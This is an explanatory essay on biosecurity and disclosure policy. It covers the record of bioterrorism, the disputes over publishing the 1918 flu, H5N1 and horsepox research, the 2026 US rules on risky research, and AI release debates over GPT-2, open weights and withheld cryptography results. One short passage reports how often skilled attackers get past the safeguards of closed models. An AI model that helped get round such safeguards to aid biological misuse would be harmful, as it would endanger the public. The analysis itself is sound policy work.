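Biological attacks have been rare and mostly unsuccessful. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015, which killed one person in total, and 42 incidents of biological terrorism between 1972 and 2014. Only one of the 42, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. *From pandemics to preparedness* lists 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019. The totals differ partly because some lists include threats and hoaxes. Cyberattacks, by contrast, are so common that researchers can compare thousands of successes and failures.

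Both sides can cite the anthrax letters. The FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher who died before any trial, so the letters probably came from an expert with a professional laboratory. They killed five people. As at Sverdlovsk, the disease did not spread from its victims, and an equally skilled person with a contagious organism might have done far more harm.

American universities have awarded roughly 250,000 doctorates in biology and medicine in the 25 years since then. Suppose that a tenth of these graduates could attempt a serious attack and that none has. Because they graduated gradually, they have had about 300,000 person-years of opportunity in total. By the 3/*n* rule, the absence of attacks over that time is evidence against a yearly share of attackers much above one in 100,000. The invented figure of one in a million is ten times lower, so this record is too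 short to test it.

The same goes for the model's results. If biological attacks that killed thousands had been happening at an average rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of going 50 years without one would be under 1%. At 0.01 a year the chance is 61%, and at 0.014 it is 50%. So the past looks safer than the last row of the table, but that row describes a future with ten times as many capable people, and the record gives no evidence about it.

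Millett and Snyder-Beattie use small attacks to estimate the risk of large ones. In past terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, an attack that killed ten times as many people was about a third as likely. If this pattern continued, about one attack in 100 would kill at least 10,000 people, so one attack a year would again give 0.01 such events a year. But the pattern covers only attacks that kill somebody, and the terrorism list has just one of those in 43 years. At that rate, the chance is about one in 4,300 a year. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence, and most of the deaths in the data came from weapons that don't copy themselves.

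They also warn that uncertainty is not reassuring when the estimated risk is tiny. If someone is 90% sure that the yearly risk is one in a million but sees a 10% chance that it is one in a thousand, the confidence-weighted average is about one in 10,000. Nearly all of that average comes from the possibility that the first estimate is wrong. But there has to be some reason to give the higher figure as much as a 10% chance.

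### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the people who worry most have not supplied such grounds. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) examines the case made by Toby Ord, another philosopher, who estimated a one in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would destroy humanity's future by 2100. Ord argues in part that as biotechnology spreads to more people, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to do terrible harm. He then asks what will happen when the people able to start a pandemic include a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

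Thorstad replies that Ord's question is not an argument. It assumes that the circle will become that wide, which is what Ord needs to show. Thorstad also cites researchers who found little evidence for alarming stories about do-it-yourself biology. Jefferson and colleagues, whom Thorstad cites too, expect that real attackers would use an imperfect organism, spread it crudely and kill far fewer people than the popular scenarios suggest.

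This is a good reply to the estimate that an irreversible catastrophe has a one in 30 chance, since such a catastrophe would require much more than a deadly epidemic. It is less effective against the fear that an amateur might one day kill many thousands. Thorstad mentions a government-commissioned study of risky virus research in which the worst case was 80 million deaths. He emphasizes that the study doesn't mention extinction, but even a fraction of a percent of that toll would be a catastrophe in the sense used here. The study covered professional laboratories, so it can't show that a hobbyist could cause such a catastrophe.

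A commenter on Thorstad's post objected that home biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023, and that nobody can have evidence from 2085 yet. Rare and new events leave almost no record before they happen, but an invented danger would leave no record too, so the lack of one isn't evidence for the danger either. Another commenter pointed out that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve by then, and suggested checking whether laboratory accidents have become more common as reading DNA has become cheaper. That would replace at least one guess with a measurement, though it wouldn't cover deliberate attacks.

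## How do biologists argue about what to publish?

The main disputes over publishing dangerous biology have all concerned work by professionals, but anyone can read a published paper. If amateurs are harmless partly because they lack knowledge, publication can give them that knowledge in a day.

### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005, *Nature* and *Science* published papers that completed the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. The papers also described a living copy of the virus that American scientists had made. *Science* required the full genetic sequence to go into GenBank, a public database.

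The journal had asked several senior health officials beforehand, and all thought the benefits of publishing far outweighed the risks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, then insisted at the last minute on a review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The government had set up this board of outside experts after the anthrax letters, and its members had taken office only that summer. They unanimously endorsed publication. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, said the journal could and would have published the paper regardless of the board's decision, because federal policy leaves research open unless the government classifies it.

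Bill Joy had warned in 2000 that knowledge alone might become enough for mass destruction, and he thought publishing the genome was an example. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the decision "extremely foolish". They thought publishing the genome was worse than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because a virus needs no plutonium and could kill far more people. They wanted scientists to publish particular insights, such as which mutation helped make the virus so deadly, and to share the full sequence only with people who had passed a security check.

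Fauci and Gerberding (2005) gave the official defence in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*. They ran the government's infectious-disease institute and the CDC, whose scientists had helped to rebuild the virus. They argued that the techniques were not new and that a worldwide ban on such research would be impossible to enforce. The work was also already useful because it showed that the H5N1 bird flu then spreading in Asia had acquired five of the ten genetic changes associated with human-to-human transmission in the 1918 virus.

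Their point about techniques doesn't fully answer Kurzweil and Joy, who objected to publishing the sequence, which was new. Kurzweil and Joy would also have let the journals publish insights like the five shared changes. The better argument for releasing everything is that nobody knows in advance who will find the next insight. Peter Palese, a virologist who had helped to rebuild the virus, later pointed out that other research after publication found ordinary flu vaccines and drugs effective against it.

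There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the sequence since. Even so, Paul Keim, a microbiologist who later chaired the board, came to wish it had taken more time.

### The bird flu papers

In October 2011, eight members of the board received two manuscripts, with instructions to destroy them after reading. In them, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo each described making a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. The original virus, H5N1, rarely infected people but had killed about 59% of those known to have caught it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects after an expert panel recommended research into whether bird flu could evolve to spread between people.

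On 21 November the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the members' explanation. They were unanimous and called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. They thought the world should know such a virus was possible in order to prepare for it, but that the details might help someone make one.

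Hardly anyone liked the compromise. According to National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?*, the editors of *Science* said that knowledge of the virus could be essential for speeding up new treatments. The World Health Organization (WHO) worried about an agreement, reached only that year, under which countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive some of the benefits. Indonesia, for example, had suffered badly from H5N1, and its officials might well ask why they should send samples abroad if they could not see the results.

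The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and reversed itself. It unanimously backed Kawaoka's revised paper and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* gives two main reasons. The scientists had explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill the animals they infected, which not everyone had understood before. The board also heard that export controls and freedom-of-information laws made it impractical to share the details selectively, so it had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

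The reversal doesn't show that most members had come to think the details were harmless. Keim said that even those who voted to publish Fouchier's paper were uneasy, and he and several others would still have preferred controlled access. David Relman, who voted against, saw nothing in the new data to reassure him. Another member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that the organisers had arranged one-sided presentations. The NIH had funded the research, ran the board and funded many of its members. One of those members, Michael Imperiale, admitted that the thought of offending the agency had crossed his mind, but said he had voted according to his conscience.

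Most of those involved agreed that the argument had come too late. The teams had finished the experiments, and Fouchier had already described his at a conference in Malta. During the March meeting, the American government announced a policy requiring its agencies to look for such risks in the research they fund.

### Horsepox

That policy didn't cover a privately funded Canadian team. David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta made horsepox, a relative of smallpox that seemed to be extinct in nature, from synthetic DNA. An American drug company paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that safer vaccines already existed, and that the paper would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox. Evans thought the world had to accept that this was possible and plan for it.

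*Science* and another journal turned the paper down. *PLOS ONE* sent it to its committee on dual-use research, which agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks, partly because the methods were already known. The journal published it in January 2018.

If several people can each release something, and one release is enough, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five journals judge a dangerous paper independently, and each has a 20% chance of accepting it. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. The authors could also put the paper on a preprint server or their own website. An editor's refusal rarely determines whether a paper comes out, but it may still be worthwhile because it can delay the paper and persuade the authors to leave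 something out.

### What openness is for

Scientists publish their methods so that others can check their results. Researchers at the A-Lab in California had to correct their claims about new materials after outsiders examined them, and a result in virology can be wrong in the same way. If nobody can repeat an experiment, governments may spend years preparing for a threat that doesn't exist or ignore a real one.

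People who make vaccines or watch wild viruses for dangerous changes also need details, and it is hard to list all these people in advance. A committee in Washington might not think to approve a laboratory in a poor country, even though that laboratory may be the first to encounter a new strain. Students learn from published methods too, and some will later work on defences.

Secrets are also hard to keep. During the H5N1 dispute, dozens of people had access to the manuscripts, and Osterholm's letter to the board reached *Science* and *Nature* within days. Another team can also repeat a discovery once it knows the result is possible. The board's first plan had this weakness, because publishing the conclusions would have shown rivals what to aim for.

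The main argument for restraint is that a journal that waits can still publish next year, but it can't take back a paper it has published. Osterholm told the board more than once that you can't unring a bell. Arturo Casadevall, who disliked censorship and at first resisted removing anything, came to agree because he did not want to publish a recipe.

An expert who wants to do harm may need only a hint, but someone less skilled needs detailed steps. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argues that information on specific ways to misuse biology would most help small groups and individuals with little expertise. Public discussion can also encourage people to try. Sandbrink notes that al-Qaeda made serious attempts to obtain anthrax only after American officials had talked about the danger of bioterrorism.

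How much a published method helps depends on the reader's hands-on skill. Anyone who thinks tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, as it was at Stepnogorsk, has less reason to fear publication. But a paper that was useless to a novice in 2012 may no longer be useless, because an AI model can now explain it and help when something goes wrong. Earlier researchers could not have taken this into account, and they can't withdraw their papers now.

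### Why amateurs share

The European and North American hobbyists' codes of ethics both treat sharing ideas, knowledge and data as a duty. This is partly because the movement depends on free instructions, since people outside universities can't easily read paywalled papers or ask a colleague for help. It also reflects a political belief that biology should not belong only to companies and institutions.

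Hobbyists also think openness makes them safer. A member who shows a project to the rest of a community laboratory gets advice, and the others can object if the work looks dangerous. Neighbours and the FBI have less reason to suspect people who describe their work in public.

Neither code has a rule for findings that would be dangerous to share. In the Tianjin guidelines, written in 2021 as a model for professional codes, scientists from several countries did ask researchers to weigh the risks of spreading their results. The lack of a rule in the two codes has probably made little difference so far, since typical hobby projects reveal nothing dangerous. It would matter more if hobbyists became more ambitious, because they publish on websites and in videos, where no editor or funder reads the work first.

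### A warning before anyone could act on it

In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to have the argument early by asking the world, in *Science*, not to create mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against such a bacterium.

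Nobody can make such a bacterium yet. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. They asked funders not to support the goal unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not want to stop work on mirror-image molecules, some of which could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

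This was much easier than the H5N1 dispute in one respect, because no finished experiment, waiting paper or promised vaccine was at stake. A technical report of about 300 pages set out the reasons, and publishing it was fairly safe because no reader could yet make a mirror bacterium. But arguing this early means that the evidence is mostly theoretical. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that scientists are divided over a ban and that no government has passed a law against such research. The line between useful molecules and steps towards a living cell may become harder to draw as the chemistry improves.

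### Access for some people

The American government failed to arrange controlled access in 2012, but it has since become practical, at least for one paper. In October 2025, *Science* published a study by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere of how well synthesis screening detects proteins redesigned by AI. The journal let them leave some data and code out of the paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds this material in tiers according to how hazardous it is.

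Applicants have to say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Biosecurity experts review each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. An endowment pays for the service, and the material can become public if it stops being dangerous. Other scientists can therefore still check the work, which opponents of the H5N1 plan had feared would be impossible.

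It probably helped that a private organisation runs the scheme and that no treaty on sharing viruses was at stake. There was also only one paper, and its authors wanted restrictions, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka opposed them. Hobbyists would probably have the same trouble with the scheme's checks as with those of DNA companies.

Some researchers want to apply the same idea to data. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a warning from scientists at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities that AI models trained on data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility could make it easier to create dangerous pathogens. In *Science* in early 2026, researchers proposed security levels for biological data, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories. Most data would stay open, and the strictest controls would cover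 a small amount of new data on dangerous viruses.

Such a rule would apply even to AI developers who take no precautions of their own, and most hobbyists would hardly notice it. It would not affect what is already in GenBank and the journals. Many countries would also have to agree to it, since a laboratory in a country without the rule could publish similar measurements.

### Money for dangerous research

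The American government has mostly restricted what research it funds rather than what scientists may publish, and its funding restrictions are now much stricter. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research suspended funding for work that might make pathogens more dangerous and promised a new policy within months. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without one. The government released the policy on 20 July 2026.

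The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven results. These include making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, changing which species it infects, helping it resist vaccines or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. A footnote adds mirror organisms. A single independent body will review borderline proposals. The penalties for breaking the rules are much the same as those for breaking the rules on DNA screening.

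Under these rules the government would probably have refused to fund the 1918 reconstruction and the H5N1 experiments. The 2024 policy that they replaced gave work on extinct pathogens the closest scrutiny rather than refusing to fund it, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

The new policy includes little about publication. It suggests that journals consider a stricter review for papers on borderline research, and it tells institutions not to release information that would compromise national security. It largely exempts work done only on a computer, even the use of AI to design a new biological agent. The policy applies once a funding proposal includes plans to make the agent. A dangerous design could therefore appear in a paper without breaking the policy, although nobody could use federal money to test it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring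 AI dangers* (2026) notes that a group of agencies will monitor this computer-only research.

Like the screening policy, this one doesn't bind hobbyists. The government only strongly encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks, and has put off dealing with privately funded research. The policy wouldn't have covered the horsepox project either.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control, gave the 2024 policy an A minus, partly because it was clear. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the new policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that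 the American Society for Microbiology also fears the policy will weaken the response to future outbreaks. About half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 concern tuberculosis, according to Huxiu, and critics point out that this disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

The policy also replaces fixed lists of agents with judgements of risk, and experts often disagree about those. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025), 18 experienced reviewers assessed up to four real student projects each. On two of the projects, their ratings covered four of the five possible levels of risk. Their estimates of how much current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%. The reviewers worked alone, and discussion might have brought their answers closer. A single national body should be more consistent than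 hundreds of separate committees, but it sees only the proposals that scientists or funders flag and a random sample of up to a quarter of the rest.

### How much delay has restraint bought?

Governments and journals have rarely held back biological research, and the best-known delays were mostly short. Warmbrod et al. (2023), in *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, call the amount of censorship surprisingly small. By the time of the H5N1 dispute, the advisory board had existed for about seven years and had reviewed only six papers, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

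| Work | Form of restraint | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Study of a possible attack on the American food supply, 2005 | Officials asked the journal to wait | 1 month |
| Kawaoka's H5N1 paper | Board advised removing details | 5 months |
| Fouchier's H5N1 paper | Board advised removing details | 7 months |
| H5N1 transmission experiments, 2012–13 | Scientists paused voluntarily | 1 year |
| Experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, 2014–17 | American government paused funding | 3 years |

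The figures for the H5N1 papers run from the board's first recommendation to publication, so they include some ordinary editing time. The pause in H5N1 experiments was supposed to last 60 days, but Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that it continued until January 2013. Stopping experiments has thus caused longer delays than withholding papers. But scientists with other funding could continue during the American pause, so it may not have delayed the knowledge by three years.

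A delay is most useful when somebody uses it to prepare. In 2013, Californian scientists reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked, and the sequence became public. The H5N1 delay had no such goal. It ended because the board had no workable alternatives left, and the world had no better defence against the virus in June 2012 than in November 2011.

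Successful restraint may also leave no trace, because a scientist who decides against a dangerous experiment has no paper to count. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the scientists behind the mirror-life warning, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up because of the risk. Her decision is public only because she chose to talk about it.

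## How do AI researchers argue about what to release?

AI researchers began to argue seriously about limiting what they release in 2019, more than a decade after biologists argued about the 1918 influenza genome. They borrowed most of their ideas from computer security, where a person who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and the public later.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, reviews and comments in bulk. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that OpenAI called this approach "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security.

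Critics used ideas from the same field to argue for publishing at once. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code because they thought attackers could build such a model anyway and defenders needed one to study. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for more openness. Only his second argument depends on defenders making good use of the model, so the two need different evidence.

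Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, trained their own version with about $50,000 of free cloud computing and published it in August to show that an attacker could do the same. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. He decided that laboratories should be able to try restraint without somebody undercutting them. His decision made little practical difference because Gokaslan and Cohen published theirs.

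In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't show whether the delay helped, because GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use to a propagandist. In 2020 the company kept the weights (the trained parameters) of GPT-3 private and let people use the model only through its servers. It did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. Meta tried a compromise in 2023 by giving the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week. Meta published the next version openly.

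### Ideas, code, data, weights and discoveries

A developer can publish some parts of its work and hold back others. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that each part helps different people. An idea is most useful to a strong team that had almost found it, such as the companies that adopted Muon from the speedrun. Code helps people who understand an idea but couldn't easily implement it. Weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model. Data is similar, because it can be expensive to collect but costs almost nothing to copy.

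In each case, the people who gain most from a publication can use it but wouldn't soon have made the same discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". AI agents have probably widened the zone since 2020, because a person who can't follow a paper can now ask an agent to turn it into working code. Publishing an idea while withholding the code therefore holds back fewer people than it did in 2019.

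AI models now also make discoveries, which they hardly did when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. Someone who reads about such a discovery may not need the model to use it. If an AI finds a flaw in widely used software, for example, anyone who learns the details may be able to exploit it, whatever computer they own.

### The case for and against open weights

Open weights let outside researchers inspect a model's parameters, retrain it to see what changes, and repeat someone else's test on exactly the same model years later. The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it at any time. Much safety research needs the access that open weights give, and few academics can get it from the companies with the strongest models.

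A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so patients' records don't have to leave the building. Many companies can host the same model and compete on price. Open weights also make it harder for a few developers to decide what everyone else may ask a model or build with one, and a hobbyist doesn't need anyone's approval to use them. Even Anthropic, which sells closed models, accepts part of this case. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its CEO, Amodei (2026), calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them.

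The disagreement is about models with dangerous capabilities, because once a model is published, nobody can recall it, monitor its use or keep its safeguards in place. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to publish one. It proposes several levels of release, with more openness for models that pass a rigorous risk assessment. This would keep most of the benefits of openness for weaker models, but it works only if somebody can tell in advance which models are dangerous.

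Closed models aren't fully safe either. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. But a company can notice the failed attempts and close the account, which it can't do when someone runs a downloaded model.

### The marginal-risk test

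In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to settle such arguments in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted researchers to stop asking whether an open-weight model could help with something harmful, since a search engine can too, and to ask how much it adds. Their test has six steps:

1. Say who might misuse the model, and how.
2. Estimate how large the risk already is without open models.
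3. Consider the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and bioweapons. Most studies had skipped several steps, so the research couldn't show how much risk open models added. They also worked through one example, the automated discovery of software flaws, and judged the added risk to be low at the time. They were more concerned about sexual images made without people's consent, a kind of abuse that open image generators had clearly made easier.

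The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in a July 2024 report. The report compared open weights with both closed models and other existing technology. It concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

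In cybersecurity, the result has changed a great deal since then, as tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 showed. Downloadable models contribute more because the protections around the strongest closed models keep ordinary customers from getting the same help there. Defenders gain from downloadable models too.

In biology, the NTIA's answer still largely holds, because there seems to be no laboratory trial of 2026's models yet. Testing a model alone might also miss what it can do with other tools. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to use a wide range of specialised biology tools for their users. If he is right, what a new open-weight agent adds will depend on which tools other people have published.

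A more basic weakness of the test is that every release changes the starting point for the next one. In an invented example, each of ten releases makes some crime 10% more common than it was before. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release added little, but after all ten the crime is about 2.6 times as common. Shevlane and Dafoe had already argued that researchers should ignore the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

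This is a good question for anyone writing a common rule, but a single company can't make the whole field follow its decision. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, for example, was weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download, so withholding Ergo would probably have protected hardly anyone. A rule that bound both Amazon and Kimi's developer might have protected people, but no such rule exists.

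### 1a3orn's critique

The argument over evidence was especially sharp in biology. In 2023 an anonymous blogger called 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that, in 1a3orn's reading, called for a ban on powerful open-source models. The post, *Propaganda or Science*, reports that none of the citations gave good evidence for the paper's conclusion. The best were statements from Anthropic, based on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest depended on a single experiment that had no control group of people without AI. A number of AI researchers shared the post, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

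In reply to *Propaganda or Science*, researchers who had run an experiment with an open-weight model agreed that it couldn't show that the models of the time significantly increased the risk from non-experts, because it had no comparison group using only Google. They still thought future models would. Another reply agreed that those models didn't seem very helpful and that the research was biased, but thought 1a3orn had understated the case for risk.

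Later work supports 1a3orn on the need for a control group. Without one, the successes with AI in Active Site's trial might have looked like evidence of danger. But the policy paper was partly about models that didn't exist yet, which no experiment could test. If a government acts on a forecast instead, it may restrict something useful for no reason.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The essay estimates that publishing them would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with keeping them closed and well protected. Nearly all of those deaths come from a small extra chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. An extra chance of 0.1% a year would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average, so an average of 100,000 would require an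 extra chance of about 0.33% or a deadlier disease.

The essay calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. As with Sotos's equation, nobody has measured that number. But the estimate explains why people who agree about the trials can still disagree about openness. Most of the expected harm comes from an event so rare that a laboratory trial could test only one of the steps leading to it.

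### Open releases in 2026

Companies have kept publishing weights during this argument. In late October, between Moonshot's two Kimi releases, the French company Mistral published Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December and presented it as an American alternative to the Chinese models, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI.

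Competition with China explains much of the American interest in open-weight models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI and proposes a legal "safe harbor" for open weights, which usually means protecting companies from liability if they meet certain conditions. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls on the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. That might well protect ordinary users, who would otherwise choose a less careful developer's model, but it would do little about criminals, who can choose whichever model refuses the fewest requests.

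In July, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies signed a letter in support of open weights. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning such models. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he thinks whether the model is open makes no difference to this danger. A ban on use by American companies would also leave the weights available to everyone else. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only if they are applied at the right points, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

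Britain has even less influence, since most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese companies. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten critical gaps in the country's approach to AI safety, including a lack of safeguards for "irreversible release". Britain's AISI isn't a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation. It tested Kimi K3 before the release, for example, but couldn't have stopped Moonshot from publishing it.

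### What Anthropic kept back about AI research

Developers of closed models withhold information as well as weights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

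The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they can't check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A House of Commons committee asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted there was a case for keeping commercial information out of a publication, but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee.

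Byrne's distinction is useful. Rival companies with thousands of chips are probably the most able to exploit this evidence. Neither members of Parliament nor hobbyists can train a frontier model with it. A confidential copy could still leak, but it would let somebody outside the company check METR's judgement. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep such information from its competitors, so outsiders can't easily judge how much of the secrecy is for safety.

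### The withheld weaknesses in cryptography

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that computers can't solve quickly. AI has become good at finding shortcuts, and Anthropic at first published what it found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was an almost ideal time to find weaknesses in new algorithms, because the world was still choosing which ones would replace those that a future quantum computer could break.

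On 30 November Anthropic published further results, this time on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of those replacements. Goldwasser writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the new quantum attack would need astronomical resources to threaten the systems in use today.

Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new American standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They are withholding their methods and even the exact dates of the discoveries, presumably because the dates could hint at how hard the weaknesses were to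 find. Both companies will finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

The difference between July and December is easy to justify. Publishing an attack on a method that nobody uses yet gives its designers time to fix or abandon it, whereas publishing an attack on a method in daily use helps criminals until everyone has replaced it. The companies haven't said whether the new attack needs only an ordinary computer. If it does, publishing it could give any competent programmer abilities that only a few experts, if anyone, had before.

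Secrecy also had drawbacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes a week of rumours that common forms of encryption were completely broken and that banks had only days left. Neither the companies nor the government had named the affected algorithms, or said whether the findings broke them or only weakened the assumptions behind them. Administrators can't prioritise replacing a weak algorithm if they don't know which one it is.

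Outsiders also can't check the discovery. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A result that only speeds up an attack is harder to confirm. Even with a computer-checked proof, an expert has to make sure it proves the right statement. Someone with a complete attack could convince doubters without revealing the method by breaking a test key the doubters chose, but this doesn't work for a partial weakness.

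The secret may not last, because two companies found weaknesses separately within months. A third laboratory might do the same, and it now knows there is something to find. The advisory board's first plan for the H5N1 papers had the same drawback. Goldwasser, who supports responsible disclosure but not slower research, also doubts that national borders or a handful of laboratories can contain mathematical discoveries. She has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her point doesn't depend on it.

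### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why these cases differ. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because attackers might well have found it anyway, the maker can usually fix it within weeks, and an update can reach users automatically. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete defence was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks all over the world. Detailed knowledge of how to enrich uranium favours attackers even more, because it doesn't help anyone build better bomb shelters.

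| | Software flaw | Dangerous pathogen | Open-weight model | Weakness in current cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains most from publication | Attackers who can use a flaw but not find one | Trained biologists, and perhaps novices with AI | People who couldn't pay for the training | Unknown while the method is secret |
| Time to deploy a defence | Often weeks | Months to years | Depends on the misuse | Months to years |
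| Physical step that remains | None | Laboratory work | None for fraud or hacking, laboratory work for biology | Probably none |
| Who can insist on restraint | Mostly custom | Funders, journals and regulators | Mostly the developer | The developers, advised by the government |

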